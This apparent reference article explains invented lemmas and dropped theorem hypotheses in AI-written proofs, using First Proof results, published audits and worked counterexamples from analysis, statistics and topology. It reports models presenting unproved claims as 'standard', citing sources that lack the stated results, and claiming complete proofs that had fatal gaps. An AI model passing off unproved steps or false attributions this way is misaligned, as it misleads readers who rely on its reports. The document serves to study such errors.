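# Invented lemmas and dropped theorem hypotheses in proofs written by AI models

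## What are invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses?

Invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses are two errors in mathematical proofs. An invented lemma is an auxiliary claim that a proof presents as established, although neither the proof nor any source establishes it. A proof drops a hypothesis when it applies a real theorem without checking or mentioning one of the theorem's conditions, and that condition is false or unproven in the case at hand. Human mathematicians make both errors. Researchers have begun to study them in AI language models because these models now write long proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and either error can appear in a proof that otherwise reads like competent mathematics.

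### Theorems, hypotheses and lemmas

A theorem is a statement that has a proof. Most theorems have an "if … then" form, and the conditions after the "if" are the theorem's hypotheses. For example, the extreme value theorem is the statement that if a function is continuous and its domain is a closed and bounded interval (one that includes both endpoints), then the function reaches a largest value somewhere on that interval. If either of these two hypotheses fails, the theorem does not apply, and the function may or may not reach a largest value.

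A lemma is a statement used to help prove a larger result. An author either proves it in the same text or cites earlier work that proves it.

A proof is then a chain of steps, each of which must follow from the hypotheses, earlier steps or known results. Valid steps from true statements lead to true conclusions, but if a proof relies on a false statement, its conclusion can be false even when every later step is valid. A single false claim invalidates a proof of any length if the claim is load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion does not follow without it.

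### The two errors in miniature

A dropped hypothesis can spoil a proof of three lines.

> **Claim.** Every continuous function *f* on the open interval (0, 1) is bounded above.
>
> 1. Since *f* is continuous, the extreme value theorem gives it a largest value *M*.
> 2. Hence *f*(*x*) ≤ *M* for every *x* in (0, 1).
> 3. So *f* is bounded above.

The claim is false because the function 1/*x* is continuous on (0, 1) but grows without limit as *x* approaches 0. Steps 2 and 3 are fine. The error is in step 1, since the extreme value theorem needs a closed interval and (0, 1) lacks both endpoints. The proof uses a true theorem and confirms that the function is continuous, without checking that the interval is closed.

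The next proof contains an invented lemma.

> **Claim.** For every whole number *N* ≥ 1 there is a prime number larger than *N*.
>
> 1. It is well known that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* ≥ 0.
> 2. Taking *n* = *N*, the number *N*² + *N* + 41 is prime.
> 3. This number is larger than *N*.

Step 1 looks plausible because the formula gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The conclusion is true, as Euclid showed by a different argument, but these three lines do not prove it. Comparing the final answer with the known one would therefore not reveal the error.

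The two errors overlap. Suppose the first proof had opened with its own lemma, "every continuous function on an interval reaches a largest value". This is the extreme value theorem with a condition missing, which makes it false and therefore an invented lemma. If the proof instead cites the theorem by name and applies it to (0, 1), the theorem is true but misapplied, and the error is a dropped hypothesis. The mathematical mistake is the same in both versions, and the label depends on whether the condition is missing from the statement or only from the application.

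### First Proof

Many of the best-documented examples come from First Proof, a series of tests begun in 2026 in which AI systems attempt research problems whose solutions are unpublished. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research, released their solutions about a week later, and commented on the best answers they had obtained from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think (*First Proof*, 2026). This first batch was an informal experiment with no official grading, and some of the solutions sent in were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. For the second batch, published in June, the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. About 30 experts refereed the results, two or three to a submission, without knowing which system had written what (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof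 Second Batch*, 2026). The October round used five systems and thirty reviewers, and introduced negative scores so that submitting an error was worse than submitting nothing (First Proof, 2026). Reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or better counted as a correct solution (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). The best system solved nine of the ten October problems, so errors from February or June are not a reliable guide to current models.

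The first batch contains a research-level example of the overlap described above. Martin Hairer asked whether the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability measure from quantum field theory (the subscript stands for three dimensions), is equivalent to the measure obtained by shifting it by a smooth function. Two measures are equivalent if they assign probability zero to the same sets. The answer is no. Abouzaid and colleagues report that a model assumed the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the free field measure, and reached the wrong answer by valid reasoning from that premise. The corresponding premise is a theorem in two dimensions but is false in three. In effect, the model's whole argument rested on a true result with its restriction on dimension removed.

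A false statement matters much less when the proof doesn't depend on it. A referee called the strategy overview in one second-batch computability theory proof "at best misleading", but rated the proof essentially flawless because nothing technical depended on the overview.

### False, open, or true but unproved

By definition, an invented lemma can be true or false, and the second batch contains examples of both. Its third problem involves a set of independent coin tosses, each landing heads with probability *p*, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The total weight of the heads is *p* on average. The task is to find the values of *p* for which this total is at least *p* with probability at least *p*.

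The UCLA Moonshot Harness (a harness is code that calls a model many times to draft, criticise and revise an answer) based its solution on a false "comparison theorem", to which the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working without a harness, assumed a similar comparison lemma with a strict inequality. The referees observed that even the weaker version with a non-strict inequality would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was an open problem at the time. Both submissions attributed their lemmas to the literature, but Abouzaid and colleagues found neither lemma in the works cited.

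The third possibility, a claim that is true or probably true but unproved, arose in a problem about matroids, combinatorial structures that generalise linear independence. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team at ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, stated as a known fact that one of its equations describes a certain nested family of matroids. It cited two sources for this, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. After spending a lot of time on the claim, the referees came to think it was probably true and agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

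In a starker example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered a geometry problem set by Larry Guth by stating a "Quoted Theorem" essentially equivalent to the problem. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper of Guth's that contains no such statement. The theorem was true, since Guth had an unpublished proof of the proposition, and the deduction from it was valid. But the answer proved nothing, because all of the difficulty lay in the theorem, which it left unproved.

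Whether an invented lemma is false, true or open affects what a referee can do. A referee can refute a false lemma with one counterexample. A true lemma has no counterexample, and if the lemma is open, nobody knows whether to look for a counterexample or a proof. A referee who tries and fails to refute a lemma has therefore not shown that it holds, and the proof still needs an argument for it.

### Explicit and silent forms

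In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) call it "premise smuggling" when a model asserts a nontrivial claim without proof or citation, typically in language that makes it sound like background knowledge. They drew the category from the comments on the first batch and then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those First Proof had tested. In the explicit form, the model introduces the claim with a phrase such as "well-known", "clearly" or "by a standard argument". One of the Flash proofs repeated the false premise about the Φ⁴₃ measure and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory."

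Mathematicians use such phrases all the time, and they are not errors in themselves. One correct solution in the second batch described results as "standard" when they came from recent papers, but this is a citation fault and does not invalidate the proof. Such a phrase is a problem when no standard argument exists or when the standard argument does not prove the claim. In the matroid problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent a long time on easy material and then justified the most crucial step by appeal to standard arguments, which the referees judged insufficient.

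In the silent form, a proof uses a real theorem or a familiar manipulation without mentioning its conditions, so there is no phrase for a reader to notice. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe a Flash proof in representation theory that used an integral formula of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika as though an extra factor in the integrand, a "twist", made no difference. The theorem covers the untwisted case, but the question was about the twist. Another Flash proof expanded the powers of a shifted random field with the ordinary binomial formula in a setting where the formula needs correction terms, and it named no theorem whose conditions a reader could look up.

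The two researchers suspect that the silent form is more common in stronger models, because these have learned more real theorems that they could misapply. This is plausible, but one reader's audit of eight proofs by a single mid-tier model cannot test it.

The other name in use is "hidden assumption". Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, apply it to proofs that use a theorem or operation without establishing or stating its hypotheses. Their examples are differentiating a function known only to be continuous, and exchanging a limit with an integral without proving uniform convergence (roughly, that a sequence of functions approaches its limit at the same pace everywhere). Read literally, this label is broader than "dropped hypothesis" because it also covers conditions that plainly hold but are left unstated, which is normal practice among mathematicians.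 "Premise smuggling" includes both bare assertions and misapplied theorems, but Banerjee and Bhattacharjee classify fabricated citations separately. A claim with a fabricated citation is still an invented lemma, since the citation does not establish it.

### Repairable and fatal gaps

A gap is a missing justification. It is repairable if a competent reader can supply what is missing, and fatal if the argument itself has to change. Referees for the second batch applied this distinction when they rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. When they were unsure how to rate a mathematical error or gap, they asked whether they would trust a mathematician with the relevant knowledge to fix it so completely that nobody needed to review the correction. If so, they considered the revision minor.

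One solution to a problem about Möbius bands had a gap of this harmless kind. A referee flagged an unclear step, which turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. By contrast, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a problem about a randomly driven heat equation cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning outside a set of measure zero. Getting from "almost everywhere" to "everywhere" was the central difficulty of the problem, and all three referees recommended rejection.

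Cases between these extremes require judgement. In the first batch, models smoothed a faceted surface near each of its corners and then glued the pieces together without making the local changes compatible. Abouzaid, who had set the question, thought the errors could be repaired, but only with significant computation. The referees of ProofCouncil's matroid proof debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

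More recent systems produce gaps of both kinds. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing proofs, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central research problems. The main conclusions still held after revision. In an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture from the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, GPT-6 Pro repaired one major error, but OSVerify then found another that invalidated the proof.

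### Errors of other kinds

Some proofs fail because of a slip in algebra or logic, not an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis. Guo and colleagues give the example of subtracting one inequality from another to conclude from *a* < *b* and *c* < *d* that *a* − *c* < *b* − *d*. With 0 < 1 and 0 < 5, this would give 0 < −4. A reader can find this error by redoing the step, without consulting any outside theorem. Other proofs miss a case, for instance by sorting functions into those that are always positive, always zero and always negative, and forgetting the ones that change sign.

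A model may also solve a different problem from the one posed. Paul Nelson's question in the first batch asked for a single function that works for every representation in a large family. Some answers chose a new function for each representation, which is much easier and already well known. This resembles a dropped hypothesis, but the missing condition comes from the question, not from a theorem used in the proof. Every step of such an answer can be correct, and checking the theorems it cites will not reveal the mistake.

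## How does a dropped hypothesis break a proof?

If a proof cites a theorem when one of the theorem's hypotheses fails, the citation does not justify the step that relies on it, even if the proof's conclusion is true. Mathematicians show why a hypothesis matters with a counterexample, a case that meets every other hypothesis but violates the theorem's conclusion.

Most of the standard counterexamples come from analysis, the part of mathematics that deals with limits, where familiar operations often carry conditions.

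### Exchanging a limit and an integral

Suppose that functions *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, … converge to a function *f* at every point. It is tempting to conclude that their integrals converge to the integral of *f*. The dominated convergence theorem permits this conclusion under four conditions:

- each *f*ₙ is measurable, a mild regularity condition that almost every function met in practice satisfies;
- *f*ₙ converges to *f* almost everywhere;
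- a single function *g* satisfies |*f*ₙ| ≤ *g* almost everywhere, for every *n*;
- *g* is integrable, which means that its integral is finite.

Coretto (2026) notes in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* that statisticians usually shorten this list of conditions to "by dominated convergence", but that users of the proof language Lean have to supply each one.

Suppose *f*ₙ equals *n* on the interval (0, 1/*n*) and 0 elsewhere. Its graph is a rectangle of height *n* and width 1/*n*, so its integral is 1 for every *n*. But at any fixed point, the values are eventually 0. For example, *f*ₙ(0.01) equals *n* up to *n* = 99 and is 0 from *n* = 100 onwards. The limit function is therefore 0 everywhere and has integral 0, even though every *f*ₙ has integral 1.

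These functions are measurable and they converge, so the hypothesis that fails must be the one about *g*. A function that dominates the whole sequence has to be at least *n* between 1/(*n* + 1) and 1/*n*, because *f*ₙ equals *n* there. This interval has length 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), so it contributes at least 1/(*n* + 1) to the integral of *g*. Adding up the contributions for *n* = 1, 2, 3, … gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, so no integrable function dominates the sequence.

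By contrast, the functions *x*ⁿ on [0, 1] satisfy all four conditions. The constant 1 dominates them, they converge to 0 everywhere except at *x* = 1, and their integrals, 1/(*n* + 1), tend to 0.

A proof can make this error and still reach a true conclusion. If the rectangles have height *n*/ln *n* instead of *n*, for *n* ≥ 3, the integral is 1/ln *n*. This tends to 0, so exchanging the limit and the integral gives the right answer. But the integral of a dominating function would have to be at least the sum of the terms 1/((*n* + 1) ln *n*), which is still infinite. The dominated convergence theorem therefore does not apply, and a proof that cited it would be invalid.

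### Differentiating under an integral

Many proofs differentiate an integral by moving the derivative inside it. The usual theorem requires the integrand to be differentiable in the parameter, for almost every *x* and throughout some neighbourhood of the parameter value. It also requires one integrable function that bounds those derivatives throughout the neighbourhood.

The uniform density on [0, *t*], which equals 1/*t* on that interval and 0 elsewhere, violates these conditions. Its integral is 1 for every *t*, so integrating first and then differentiating with respect to *t* gives 0. Differentiating first gives −1/*t*² inside the interval, and integrating this over a length of *t* gives −1/*t*.

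The discrepancy comes from the moving endpoint. As *t* grows, the rectangle under the density becomes lower and longer. Differentiating inside the integral accounts for the loss of height but misses the new area at the right-hand edge, which appears at the rate 1/*t* and exactly cancels the loss. At a fixed point *x*, the density jumps from 0 to 1/*x* when *t* reaches *x*, so it has no derivative in *t* there. Coretto notes that the theorem's differentiability hypothesis therefore fails before one needs to check for a bounding function.

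Much of statistical theory relies on this exchange, including the Cramér–Rao inequality, which sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator (one whose average equals the true parameter). Applied carelessly to *n* independent observations from the uniform distribution, the inequality gives a limit of *t*²/*n*. But multiplying the largest observation by (*n* + 1)/*n* gives an unbiased estimator of *t* with variance *t*²/(*n*(*n* + 2)). With ten observations, the supposed minimum is *t*²/10, but the estimator's variance is *t*²/120. The dropped condition leads to a false theorem here, even if every calculation after the exchange is correct.

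### Convergence at a moving point

Pointwise convergence means that *f*ₙ(*θ*) tends to *f*(*θ*) for each fixed *θ*. This does not imply that *f*ₙ(*a*ₙ) tends to *f*(*a*) when the points *a*ₙ converge to *a*.

For a counterexample, let *f*ₙ(*θ*) be the larger of 0 and 1 − |*nθ* − 1|. The graph is a tent over the interval from 0 to 2/*n*, with a peak of height 1 at 1/*n*. As *n* grows, the tent narrows and moves towards 0. At *θ* = 0.1, the value is 0 from *n* = 20 onwards. The value at every other fixed point also eventually stays at 0, so the limit is 0 everywhere. Yet at the moving point *a*ₙ = 1/*n*, the value is 1 for every *n*. The functions and their limit are all continuous, so continuity alone does not prevent this mismatch.

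A sufficient extra condition is that the convergence is uniform near *a*, so that the largest gap between *f*ₙ and *f* in some neighbourhood of *a* tends to 0. If *f* is also continuous at *a*, the argument takes one line:

> |*f*ₙ(*a*ₙ) − *f*(*a*)| ≤ |*f*ₙ(*a*ₙ) − *f*(*a*ₙ)| + |*f*(*a*ₙ) − *f*(*a*)|

Uniform convergence makes the gap between *f*ₙ and *f* small wherever *a*ₙ is, and continuity makes the remaining term small. In the tent example, the largest gap is 1 for every *n*.

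The same issue arises in proofs about maximum likelihood estimators, which choose the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. A common proof that the estimator's error is approximately normal in large samples expands an equation around the true parameter. The expansion contains an average of second derivatives, evaluated at some point between the true value and the estimate. The proof then applies the law of large numbers to this average. But the law applies to a fixed parameter, and the intermediate point depends on the data, so it changes with every new observation. Even for a fixed parameter, the average may fail to converge on a set of outcomes with probability zero. This set may differ from one parameter to the next, and since there are uncountably many parameters, the union of these sets may have positive probability.

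Coretto found this gap while translating the proofs of five classical statistical results into Lean. Of the 32 conditions the translation revealed, the cited sources stated 22 and assumed nine without stating them. The remaining one was the missing condition at the random point. The theorem about the estimator is true, and the uniform version of the law, which is in textbooks, repairs the step. So human authors also cite results that do not quite justify a step, and expert readers supply what is missing.

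A similar failure occurs with directions instead of points. One example is the function of two variables that equals 1 on the parabola *b* = *a*², except at the origin, and 0 everywhere else. A straight line through the origin meets the rest of the parabola at most once, so along every such line the function is 0 near the origin and its derivative there is 0. But at the points (*t*, *t*²) the function equals 1, so its change from the origin divided by *t* is 1/*t*, which is 100 at *t* = 0.01. Coretto uses this example to distinguish two notions of derivative in statistics. The influence function, which measures how an estimate reacts to a small contamination of the data, is a derivative along fixed directions. The functional delta method, a theorem about the large-sample behaviour of estimates, needs control along directions that change with the sample. An influence function is therefore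 not enough to justify using the delta method.

### Missing compactness

A subset of the real line is compact if it is closed and bounded. Every sequence in a compact set has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set, and many existence proofs depend on this. To show that a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum, one chooses points in the set whose values approach the greatest lower bound, extracts a convergent subsequence, and shows that its limit is a minimiser.

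This can fail on the whole real line. The function 1/(1 + *x*²) equals 1/101 at *x* = 10 and 1/10,001 at *x* = 100. Its greatest lower bound is 0, but it never equals 0. If the function's values along a sequence of points tend to 0, the absolute values of those points tend to infinity, so the sequence has no convergent subsequence. The proof does work for a continuous function that tends to +∞ as *x* → ±∞, because a minimising sequence then has to stay within a bounded interval.

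The maximum can escape to infinity even when the limit function has a unique maximum. Take *M*(*θ*) = −*θ*²/(1 + *θ*⁴), which has its only maximum, 0, at *θ* = 0, but also comes close to 0 far from the origin. Let *M*ₙ be the same function with a narrow bump of height 2/*n*² added at *θ* = *n*. The functions differ by at most 2/*n*², so *M*ₙ converges to *M* uniformly. For *n* = 10, *M*(10) is about −0.01 and the bump adds 0.02, so *M*₁₀(10) is about 0.01, which is higher than the value at the origin, 0. The maximum of *M*ₙ therefore lies near *n* and moves off to infinity as *n* grows, so an estimator that maximises *M*ₙ would never approach the true value, 0.

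Compactness can also fail in ordinary statistical models. Coretto explains that the normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation has a non-compact parameter set. If the mean equals a single observation, the log-likelihood of that observation is about 3.7 for a standard deviation of 0.01 and about 8.3 for 0.0001, and it keeps growing as the standard deviation shrinks. The standard theorem for compact parameter sets does not apply. The estimator still converges to the true values, but proving this requires a different argument.

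OpenAI's o3 made an error of this type when tested on a question from *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 500 unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The question asked whether a certain part of a family of functionals (rules that assign a number to each function) varies continuously. o3 first argued that it does for compactly supported functions, which are zero outside some compact set. To extend the result to all bounded continuous functions, it cut each function off outside larger and larger compact sets and stated that the cut-off functions converge uniformly to the original.

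The constant function 1 on the real line refutes this statement. A compactly supported function is 0 far enough from the origin, so it differs from the constant by 1 there. The cut-off functions converge to 1 at every point, but their largest difference from 1 never falls below 1. The statement is true for functions that tend to 0 at infinity. For example, cutting off exp(−*x*²) outside the interval from −3 to 3 changes it by at most exp(−9), or about 0.0001.

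The error mattered because o3 then used the fact that a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous, whereas a pointwise limit need not be. An automated checker that Nie and colleagues built from language models found the false statement and produced the same counterexample, and a human reviewer approved the checker's reasoning. The checker accepted the argument for compactly supported functions, so the gap affects only the extension to the larger class.

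The same step lacks another condition, which the checker did not mention, so the cut-off functions may not exist. The question allows spaces such as a "hedgehog", which consists of intervals of length 1, one for each whole number, all joined at one end, called the centre. The distance between points on different intervals is measured through the centre. Any region around the centre, however small, contains a point from each interval at the same positive distance from the centre, and no subsequence of these points converges. No compact set can therefore contain a whole region around the centre, so every compactly supported continuous function must be 0 at the centre. But o3 needed such functions to equal 1 on compact sets that eventually include the centre.

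Topologists rely on similar finiteness conditions. The Lefschetz fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from a suitable compact space to itself fixes some point if its Lefschetz number is not zero. Abouzaid and colleagues report, in the first batch of First Proof, that two AI-written answers to a question by Shmuel Weinberger contained a false theorem of this kind. Weinberger's counterexample is a translation of the real line, such as *x* ↦ *x* + 1, which moves every point but has Lefschetz number −1 as the answers defined it.

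Other answers to the same question assumed that a double cover always has twice the Euler characteristic of the space it covers. The Euler characteristic is a whole number that describes the shape of a space. The assumption is correct for finite complexes, which are spaces built from finitely many simple pieces. For instance, the projective plane has Euler characteristic 1, and the sphere, which is its double cover, has 2. But Weinberger described an infinite complex that has Euler characteristic 1 and whose double cover also has 1.

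### Assuming that a solution is unique

A proof may show that one solution has a useful property and then attribute that property to "the" solution. This step is valid only if the solution is unique.

For differential equations of the form *y*′ = *F*(*y*), the standard uniqueness theorem requires *F* to be Lipschitz near the starting value, which means that the difference between two values of *F* is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their inputs. Continuity of *F* guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is the only one. For example, *y*′ = √|*y*| with *y*(0) = 0 has the solution *y* = 0 for all time. Another solution is *y* = *t*²/4 for *t* ≥ 0, since its derivative and its square root both equal *t*/2. The equation has infinitely many solutions with this starting value, because a solution can stay at 0 for any length of time before starting to rise.

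The square root is continuous but not Lipschitz near 0. Between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in the input, and this ratio grows without limit as the interval shrinks toward 0. A proof with the step "the solution starts at zero, where the rate of change is zero, so it remains zero" has dropped the Lipschitz condition.

Symmetry arguments often contain the same gap. If a function does not change when *x* becomes −*x*, and *x* is a minimiser, then −*x* is one too. If there is only one minimiser, the two must coincide, so *x* = 0. This argument works for a strictly convex function (one whose graph curves upwards everywhere), which has at most one minimiser. The function (*x*² − 1)² has the same symmetry, but its graph curves downwards near 0. A proof that relied on symmetry alone would place its minimiser at 0, where the function equals 1, but its minimum value,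 0, occurs at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1.

Ordinary convexity is not enough for uniqueness. Coretto points out that the LASSO, a regression method that penalises large coefficients, may have several minimisers when there are more variables than observations. Consider one observation with value 3 and two identical variables, and minimise

> ½(3 − *b*₁ − *b*₂)² + |*b*₁| + |*b*₂|.

The minimum is 2.5, and the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all reach it. A symmetric solution exists, but a proof cannot assume that the method will return it. A proof must also specify which minimiser is meant before making a probability statement about "the" LASSO estimate.

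### "Almost everywhere" at the key point

The problem about a randomly driven heat equation, from the second batch of First Proof, was to determine whether the equation has at most one invariant probability measure. A measure is invariant if a process whose starting state is drawn from it keeps that distribution at all later times.

A simple process shows why one exceptional point can matter. Its state is a number between 0 and 1. If the state is 0, it stays at 0. From any other state, it jumps to a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution is invariant. From every starting state except 0, the distribution after one jump is absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform distribution, meaning that it gives probability zero to every set that has probability zero under the uniform distribution. Since the state 0 has probability zero under the uniform distribution,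 this property holds for *almost every* starting state. But a process that starts at 0 stays there, so the distribution concentrated at 0 is a second invariant measure. If the property held for *every* starting state, no invariant measure could be concentrated on a set that has probability zero under the uniform distribution.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submission claimed a complete and unconditional proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that it correctly proved, by classical arguments, that an invariant measure exists. To prove uniqueness, it needed absolute continuity for every starting state, which it called the "key point". It cited a result about the resolvent, which averages the distribution of the process over time with exponentially decreasing weights, but that result gives absolute continuity only for almost every starting state. The editors thought a non-expert would find the error hard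 to isolate.

The conclusion was true, but the step missing from ChatGPT's submission was a substantial piece of mathematics. ProofCouncil, a harness that relied mainly on the same model, submitted a correct proof of uniqueness. It first proved an estimate for the equation's irregular drift term, using a recent tool called the stochastic sewing lemma, and then derived the absolute continuity it needed from that estimate. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The mathematicians who set the problem needed four to five weeks for their own solution, partly because the drift is too irregular for the classical methods.

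### A theorem about a different kind of map

In another problem from the second batch, the dropped condition was the type of map. Richard Schwartz had proved that a flat Möbius band with a smooth isometric embedding in three-dimensional space must be more than √3 ≈ 1.73 times as long as it is wide. An isometric map preserves lengths along the surface, like bending paper without stretching it.

For First Proof, Schwartz asked about bands divided into triangles and about "squeeze maps", which shorten each triangle's edge on the band's boundary and lengthen its other two edges. For example, a triangle with a boundary edge of length 2 and other edges of length 1.41 might end up with lengths 1.9, 1.5 and 1.5. Such a map is not isometric on any triangle. Schwartz had worded the problem so that nobody could apply the published theorem directly.

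For the lower bound, the submission from Momus, a harness that a team at Princeton had built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, appealed to Schwartz's theorem as though it covered "any embedded ruled Moebius band". Abouzaid and colleagues objected that this claim was essentially the statement to be proved, and that the theorem does not apply because squeeze maps are not isometric on the triangles. This is weak evidence about what the underlying model could do, because the solution was described in the submission as only partial and the Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of the run.

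The other three systems also started from Schwartz's work, but they adapted the proof to squeeze maps instead of citing the theorem. The referees accepted all three solutions subject to minor revisions. An author who adapts a proof has to check each step in the new setting, whereas citing the theorem requires its original hypotheses to hold.

One accepted solution, by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, contained a milder mismatch. It attributed a smooth isometric embedding to Michael Sadowsky, whose construction has only one continuous derivative. The referees did not lower their rating for this, because Halpern and Weaver had published a smooth embedding in 1977 and correcting the reference would close the gap.

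### A formula used with an extra factor

Paul Nelson's question in the first batch of First Proof shows how much a seemingly small change to a formula can matter. It concerns integrals of a product of two functions, each associated with a representation of a matrix group, whose theory Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika developed. Nelson's version shifts the argument of one function, before integrating, by a matrix that depends on the other function's representation. He asked whether a single choice of the shifted function can make the resulting integral finite and nonzero for every representation in a large family, if the other function can be chosen to suit each representation.

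In the smallest case, the twist multiplies the integrand by an oscillating factor, and for a suitable choice of functions the integral becomes a Gauss sum. Arithmetic modulo 5 gives an example. Assign the signs +1, −1, −1 and +1 to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. (The sign is +1 for the numbers that are squares modulo 5.) Without the twist, the integral is proportional to the sum of the signs:

> 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0

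With the twist, each number *a* also receives the weight exp(2π*ia*/5). The imaginary parts cancel, and the real parts give

> cos 72° − cos 144° − cos 216° + cos 288° = √5 ≈ 2.24

For the same functions, the integral is therefore zero without the twist and nonzero with it, so we cannot tell from a theorem about the untwisted integral alone whether the twisted one vanishes.

The Gemini 2.5 Flash proof that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited applied the untwisted formula anyway and concluded that the required function need not exist, although it always does. Nelson's published solution uses a functional equation of Godement and Jacquet to relate the twisted integral to a different one before showing that it is nonzero.

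## What do invented lemmas look like in research proofs?

Problem setters and referees traced many failures in the first two First Proof batches, with answers dating from February to June 2026, to particular statements. First Proof reports that in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems without a harness.

### A false premise about a random field

Hairer's question in the first batch was about random fields on a three-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite faces are glued together. The simplest such field, the Gaussian free field, is a sum of waves with independent, normally distributed heights that are typically smaller at higher frequencies. In two or more dimensions, the heights fall too slowly for the sum to converge at individual points, but averages of the field weighted by smooth functions still exist.

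Formally, the Φ⁴ measure multiplies the probability of each field Φ by exp(−¼∫Φ⁴), which makes large values of the field less likely. That integral is infinite, so mathematicians first remove all waves above some frequency *N*, add a correction that grows with *N*, and then let *N* tend to infinity. In two dimensions, the resulting measure is equivalent to the free field. In three dimensions, the two are mutually singular, so some set of fields has probability 1 under one measure and probability 0 under the other. Abouzaid and colleagues note that, in a certain sense, the behaviour changes at dimension 8/3.

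An infinite list of independent standard normal numbers shows how singularity can arise. If we add 1 to every number, the average of the first *n* tends to 1 instead of 0, so the limit of the average distinguishes the two distributions with certainty. If we instead add 1/*k* to the *k*th number, the distributions stay equivalent, because the squares of the shifts, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, have a finite sum. This is a case of the Cameron–Martin theorem, which also implies that shifting the free field by a smooth function gives an equivalent measure.

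Hairer asked whether the same is true of the Φ⁴ measure in three dimensions. The model's premise was that this measure is equivalent to the free field, and from there the wrong answer follows in three steps:

> 1. The Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the free field.
> 2. Hence the shifted Φ⁴ measure is equivalent to the shifted free field.
> 3. The shifted free field is equivalent to the free field, by Cameron–Martin, and so to the Φ⁴ measure.

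Steps 2 and 3 are correct, but step 1 removes everything that distinguishes the Φ⁴ measure from a Gaussian one, and Hairer's question was about that difference. Dimension 3 is the borderline case for equivalence under shifts, so he was asking whether equivalence holds there.

In their solution, Hairer and Jacopo Peroni construct a property that separates the original measure from the shifted one. They cut the field off at frequency *N*, form a corrected version of its cube, average this against the shift function, and divide by log *N* raised to a power between ½ and 1. The result tends to 0 for a field with the Φ⁴ distribution. The shift adds a term that grows at least as fast as log *N*, so the result does not tend to 0 for the shifted field.

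All three Gemini 2.5 Flash proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined for this question reached the same wrong answer, but only one explicitly stated the false equivalence. Another called it a "standard result" that the corrected square and cube of the free field have finite averages against smooth functions. This is true of the square but not of the cube. In three dimensions, the correlation between the field's values at distance *r* behaves like 1/*r*, so for the cube it behaves like 1/*r*³. A thin shell of radius *r* has volume proportional to *r*², so integrating over the shells amounts to integrating 1/*r*, which diverges near 0. In two dimensions, the correlation grows only like log(1/*r*), whose cube has a finite integral. The mistake is easy to make. Hairer warns that a tempting heuristic for the *correct* answer also treats the cube as well defined.

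### A "standard" result that never holds

ChatGPT 5.2 Pro did much better on Nelson's question about twisted integrals. In its best attempt, it found a suitable shifted function, as in Nelson's solution, and correctly reduced the problem to choosing a second function *V* that makes a certain integral nonzero. Nelson calls this nonvanishing "the key point".

The model tried to choose *V* so that the integrand would be constant wherever it was nonzero, which would make the integral nonzero. Such a choice is not possible in general. In the smallest case, the integral is a Gauss sum like the one modulo 5 above, whose terms are four different complex numbers.

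Nelson found the error by looking for the first place where the answer claimed more than is generally true about where *V* vanishes. That place was a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Multiplying the argument of *V* by a scalar multiplies the value of *V* by a nonzero number, so if *V* is nonzero at one matrix, it is nonzero at every scalar multiple of that matrix. The support condition in the supposed standard result contradicts this, which is why Abouzaid and colleagues report that it "never holds". Nelson's question has a positive answer, so the false lemma led towards a true conclusion.

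### A comparison lemma stronger than the known results

The second-batch problem about weighted coins is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. Most values are easy to rule out. For *p* between ½ and 1, take two coins of weight ½. Their total reaches *p* only if both land heads, and the probability of that is *p*², which is less than *p*. For *p* between ⅓ and ½, take three coins of weight ⅓. At least two must land heads, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* = 0.4, for example, this is only 0.352. Short arguments show that ½ and 1 do work, so the difficulty lies in the range up to ⅓.

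UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both handled this range with two lemmas. In ChatGPT's version, a comparison lemma reduced arbitrary weights to equal ones, and an estimate for the binomial distribution covered equal weights. Equal weights are much easier because only the number of heads matters. With four coins of weight ¼ and *p* = 0.3, for example, at least two must land heads, which has probability 0.348. The comparison lemma let ChatGPT avoid working with arbitrary weights, where counting heads is not enough. The referees found the rest of ChatGPT's argument straightforward and apparently correct.

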